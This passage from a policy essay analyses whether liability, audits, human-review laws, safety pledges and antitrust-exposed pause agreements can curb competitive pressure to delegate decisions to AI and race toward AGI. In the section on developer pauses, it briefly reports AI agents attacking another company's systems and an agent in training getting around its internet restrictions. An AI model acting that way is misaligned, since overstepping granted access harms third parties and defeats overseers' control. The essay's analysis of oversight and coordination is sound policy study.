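Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would measure delegation, which Davidson thinks could be good for people. A better test of control would be to pick some of those decisions at random, have the owners order a change, and record whether the change happened, how long it took and what it cost. If changes became slower and more expensive each year, owners would be losing control even if their profits rose.

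## Can rules or agreements relieve the pressure?

A rule or agreement relieves competitive pressure only if it reduces what a firm gains by handing a decision to AI when its rivals do not. In the insurers' game, Alder gained $3 million a year by dropping human review while Birch kept it. If the two promised each other to keep human review, each would still gain by breaking the promise. The automation tax in the layoff trap and Pinter's charge on AI capacity reduce the gain from using more AI, and damages for overcharging reduce the gain from using pricing software.

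A measure can pass this test and still waste money if it keeps adjusters who cost more than the errors they prevent. Ideally, insurers would drop review only in those cases.

### Making insurers pay for their errors

Liability can produce this result, provided that claimants usually get paid. As before, review costs each insurer $1 million a year and prevents h million of harm. If an insurer without review has to compensate claimants for a share q of that harm, it expects to pay qh. It drops review only if

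1 > qh.

With h at 4 and a 20% chance of being held to account, the expected payment is 0.8. Alder therefore drops review and is 0.2 better off, although the review was worth four times its cost. Birch does the same. Together they save 2 on adjusters and pay out 1.6, and claimants bear the other 6.4 of the harm.

The expected liability payment only has to exceed the 1 that Alder saves by dropping review, even though Alder gained 3 in total when it alone dropped review. The rest of that gain came from undercutting Birch, which Alder can afford to do only while its costs are lower. Once the expected payment is above 1, dropping review raises Alder's costs, so it has no saving to pass on as a cheaper premium.

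| Harm that review prevents ($ million a year) | Chance of paying above which the insurer keeps review |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none is high enough |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 20 | 5% |

The top row shows an advantage of liability. Even an insurer that paid for every error would rightly drop review there, because the review costs twice as much as the errors.

Courts could also award larger damages. With h at 4 and q at 20%, damages of more than 1.25 times the harm would be enough to make the insurer keep the review, and damages of five times the harm would make its expected payment equal to the harm it causes. American courts sometimes award punitive damages, but usually for worse conduct than a mistake.

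The real chance of paying may be far below 20%. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth over its care-prediction software, only about 0.2% of patients appeal denied claims. If Alder paid for that share of its errors, $4 million of harm a year would cost it $8,000.

### Records, audits and insurance

A homeowner who received $3,200 for a $4,000 ceiling has to show that Alder made a mistake. This is much easier if Alder must record what its software read and recommended, and hand over that record in a dispute. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume it was defective if the defendant withholds relevant evidence. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose payout was too low.

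Audits catch errors that customers never notice. Suppose claimants make Alder pay for 20% of the harm, and an auditor rechecks a random tenth of all claims and makes Alder pay for every error found. The chance of paying rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, and the expected payment to 1.12, so Alder keeps its adjusters. If rechecking a claim costs as much as reviewing it, the audit costs about $100,000 a year per insurer and preserves $1 million worth of review at each. But the auditor has to choose the claims, because Alder would prefer to show its best ones.

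Liability insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep adjusters. If Alder buys cover at a flat price, it pays the same with or without adjusters, so it has no financial reason to keep them. If the price depends on whether adjusters review Alder's claims, dropping them raises its premium every year, whereas a lawsuit might come only after three years. The company selling the cover can only price it this way if it can check what Alder does, so it too needs records and audits.

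A firm might also try to blame its software. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it said that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

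The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the principle is sensible, since an airline that escaped liability by using a chatbot would have one more reason to use it. The case also shows why companies are often unlikely to have to pay. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and was willing to pursue a few hundred dollars through a tribunal, but many passengers would have no such evidence and wouldn't pursue so small a claim.

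Liability fails if nobody can find the owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers AI systems that sell a service, pay for their own computing and hide who profits from them. An untraceable tax-filing service could avoid tax itself and undercut honest competitors. Fagan suggests giving ownership to whoever first takes control of such a system, plus a bounty if the system isn't worth owning. He accepts that this isn't a significant problem today, because owners usually identify themselves to collect their profits.

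### Does a signature count as a human decision?

Other laws require a person to take part in a decision, whatever errors cost. In 2026 California banned employers from dismissing workers based on an AI's decision alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

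The EU duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide every case. The high-risk list also includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling home insurance claims, so Alder could dismiss its adjusters without breaching Article 14.

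Suppose a law required a person to approve every claim, but a quick click counted as approval. If clicking took a twentieth as long as a proper review, it would cost Alder $50,000 a year instead of $1 million. Alder would keep 95% of the saving from abandoning proper review, and the software's errors would reach customers as before.

European data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and courts have refused to let token human approval exempt a decision from that restriction. Uber said its staff had been involved in deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but in April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that their role was little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final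 decision.

California's privacy regulations similarly count a decision as having human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A court could interpret the state's ban on dismissals differently, but a ban that required less human involvement would be easy to evade.

A reviewer's signature alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy the stricter laws, but somebody has to prove that the reviewer did nothing more than sign. Journalists had internal documents showing how little time Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, but most employees and patients have no similar evidence. A requirement that humans make the decisions would be stronger if firms had to record how long reviewers spent and what they looked at, and if a regulator could plant known errors to see whether reviewers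 noticed them. Without these measures, reviewers will probably stop checking, for the same reasons that people become careless with reliable software.

Even when firms obey a duty to review, it requires the same review whether errors do $500,000 of harm or $4 million, and it may keep reviewers in place who turn correct answers into wrong ones. A duty makes the most sense where a single error does serious harm that money can't easily repair, such as a wrongful dismissal that ends a career. Liability is better suited to errors that money can easily repair, such as a slightly low payment for a ceiling.

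### When the profitable practice is the problem

Sometimes a firm gains from harmful conduct that a human reviewer would approve, as in online advertising. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* describes competition there as "toxic" because it rewards companies that are better at profiling and manipulating their users. It cites the UK competition authority's estimate that publishers earn about 70% less if they give up advertising based on personal data while their competitors keep using it.

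More competitors wouldn't remove that penalty, and might well increase it. The article instead proposes banning manipulative design and requiring companies to get a user's consent before using personal data to target advertisements. When Apple asked iPhone users whether apps could track them, most refused. If every publisher had to ask, each would lose less by respecting the answer, since its rivals would have less data too. Publishers would then have more reason to compete on the quality of their articles. But they might all lose some of the 70%, because advertisers may pay less in total when they can't target people. Free websites would then have less money to spend.

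### A race between speed and safety

The companies that build the most capable AI have publicly promised to restrain themselves, so they are a useful test of whether voluntary restraint can work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

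With more competitors, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from it.

It can be rational for a company to join a race to build AGI even if every company would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose five companies are racing, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company $50 billion, including those that stay out. A sixth company that stays out expects to lose $15 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, which raises its expected loss to $16 billion, but it also gets a one-in-six chance of a $60 billion prize if there is no catastrophe. That chance is worth 0.68 × $60 billion / 6 = $6.8 billion, so joining reduces its overall expected loss to $9.2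 billion.

This may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may sincerely want common rules because these would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Their sincerity is hard to verify, since the same rules could also keep out newcomers. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, makes that objection, comparing AI safety rules to letting makers of branded drugs write the approval process for generics. In the model, a leading company could want fewer competitors both because the race would be safer and because it would be more likely to win.

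The model also implies that restricting each company's computing power always delays AGI but makes it safer only when many companies are competing. When there are few companies, extra resources can reduce the danger because the companies spend part of them on safety. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also lead private companies to be more careful. These results depend on companies understanding the risk and expecting to suffer from it. A company that thinks catastrophe is impossible would consider only the potential gains.

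### How much one company can achieve alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes make the whole race safer by committing to caution, because its rivals then slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much such a commitment could achieve, using a model in which AI labs choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, so a month's delay reduces the danger at the speeds relevant to the example.

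A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if this lowers the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

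If a common rule slowed all the labs equally, no lab would lose its place in the race, and the labs would weigh the whole danger, rather than each weighing only a third of it. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction in danger of just 0.25%. So most of the pressure comes from the prize, although the prize matters more because each lab neglects the danger to others.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
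|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops | 0.06%, the others 35% | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

A single lab that nearly stops achieves about a quarter of what it would if the others also nearly stopped. Even that depends on rivals slowing down in response. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Otherwise, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hopeful result about commitment may therefore not hold in every market.

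The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the hurdle for a racing lab is about 7 times that of a common rule, down from 33 times. The model also leaves out the labs' income from customers and what customers lose by waiting. A rule that stretched 18 months of progress to 69 months could delay useful medicines by years, so the safest rule in the table isn't necessarily the best one for society.

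Gan also finds that labs would slow down on their own if each published all its discoveries immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In reality, labs would withhold some findings and other findings would reach foreign competitors, but the result shows that labs in the model race because they can keep a lead.

### What developers promised and what they did

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the company made its restraint depend on its rivals' position. The change doesn't prove bad faith, since the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place.

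Developers are also handing some of their own research to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these figures, so the exact share is uncertain. Rivalry may not have caused the increase, since a monopolist would also want faster research. But if AI does speed up research, a lab that holds back falls further behind each month than it used to.

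Many people at AI companies want a way to slow down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The statement notes that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't call for a pause, and the signatories disagree about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the arrangements before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

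Companies did pause work when their own systems got out of control. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

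These pauses show that a developer can stop despite competition. They are weak evidence that a developer would stop for the sake of others, because OpenAI had its own reasons to regain control of systems that were breaking into other companies. It could have faced lawsuits, lost customers or suffered a break-in itself. A developer would have less reason to stop if its model mainly endangered strangers, years later.

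Governments can also make a company hold back a model it would otherwise offer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities. Restricting one model at a time can leave the affected company behind its rivals, so these restrictions relieve the pressure only if every company expects the same treatment at the same level of capability.

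### The September call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with access much like an employee's, then coordination within the industry, then coordination between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

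An agreement to slow down does little if nobody can tell who is breaking it, so evaluators could be necessary even though they don't reduce what a company gains by moving faster. Under strategic complementarity, where each lab would gladly go slowly if it were sure the others would, reliable information might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab gains by moving faster even if the others go slowly, detected cheating must also have consequences, such as a fine.

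*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other reasons for the companies to hesitate, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company about to go public needs to persuade investors that it will grow, which is harder if it has just promised to slow down.

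On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

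The accord does very little to reduce what a company gains from moving first. In Gan's model, safety work lowers the risk even without a limit on speed. If every lab spent 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, while the labs would spend even more on capability research. That is a large reduction, so a good audit could be worth having even if it didn't slow the race. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings, which makes it harder for customers, insurers and courts to act on them.

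The accord now has some deadlines. US officials met the six signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies hired auditors on time, but it will take longer to find out whether an auditor can delay a profitable release.

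### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition law makes it harder for rivals to agree to hold back. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) discusses the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm for most agreements between competitors, but they treat some kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause could fall into that category because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

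Safety may not be a good defence even if a court weighs an agreement's benefits. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous for the profession.

Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small, but so is the likely effect. If the companies sign a formal agreement, the risk is much greater. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk is somewhere in between. Commitments, notice to rivals, inspections and penalties would make the pause more likely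 to last, but would also make a court more likely to find an illegal agreement.

The law has good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, as the example of the two insurers shows. If Alder and Birch agreed to keep human review, their customers would suffer fewer errors but pay higher premiums. With h at 3, customers would be worse off overall, although the combined gain to insurers and customers would be positive. If h were 0.5, the agreement would mostly be a way to charge customers more. A judge who heard only that the agreement was about safety couldn't distinguish between these cases.

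Four subscribers to AI services made a similar complaint on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (as xAI is now also known) and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but object to companies arranging this among themselves.

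The claim has an obvious weakness, since several executives publicly agreeing with an essay may not amount to an agreement to do anything. The case has continued anyway. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoked arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the subscribers opposed this in October. In November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused the separation. That ruling doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law, but years of litigation and possible triple damages could discourage a company from joining a pause, even one that would eventually be ruled legal.

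Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for one. Each may be right about a different step, because a company can invite evaluators in without an agreement with its rivals, but it needs one to coordinate its pace with theirs.

A waiver could take several forms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. In March, Lawfare published Felstead's proposal that the competition authorities issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety work. Guidance would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

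A law that required every developer to stop at a defined level of danger would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers who sued say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Felstead thinks such a law is the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

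An American law would also not cover Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*'s objection that a global framework without China "is not quite global", and notes that Amodei said in his essay that he wanted to widen America's lead. A country that hopes to use a slowdown to get further ahead will struggle to persuade its rival to join. But if American companies compete mainly with each other, a national law could remove much of the pressure, at least until a foreign competitor came close.

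The law would need inspections and penalties for the same reason that liability needs records and audits. Suppose a secret month of extra training is worth $2 billion to a developer and inspectors have a 40% chance of discovering it. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. With an 80% chance of discovery, it would have to exceed only $2.5 billion. Large training runs need data centres and a lot of electricity, so they are probably easier to detect than an adjuster who has stopped reading claims. But a developer could still disguise some of its research as work for customers.
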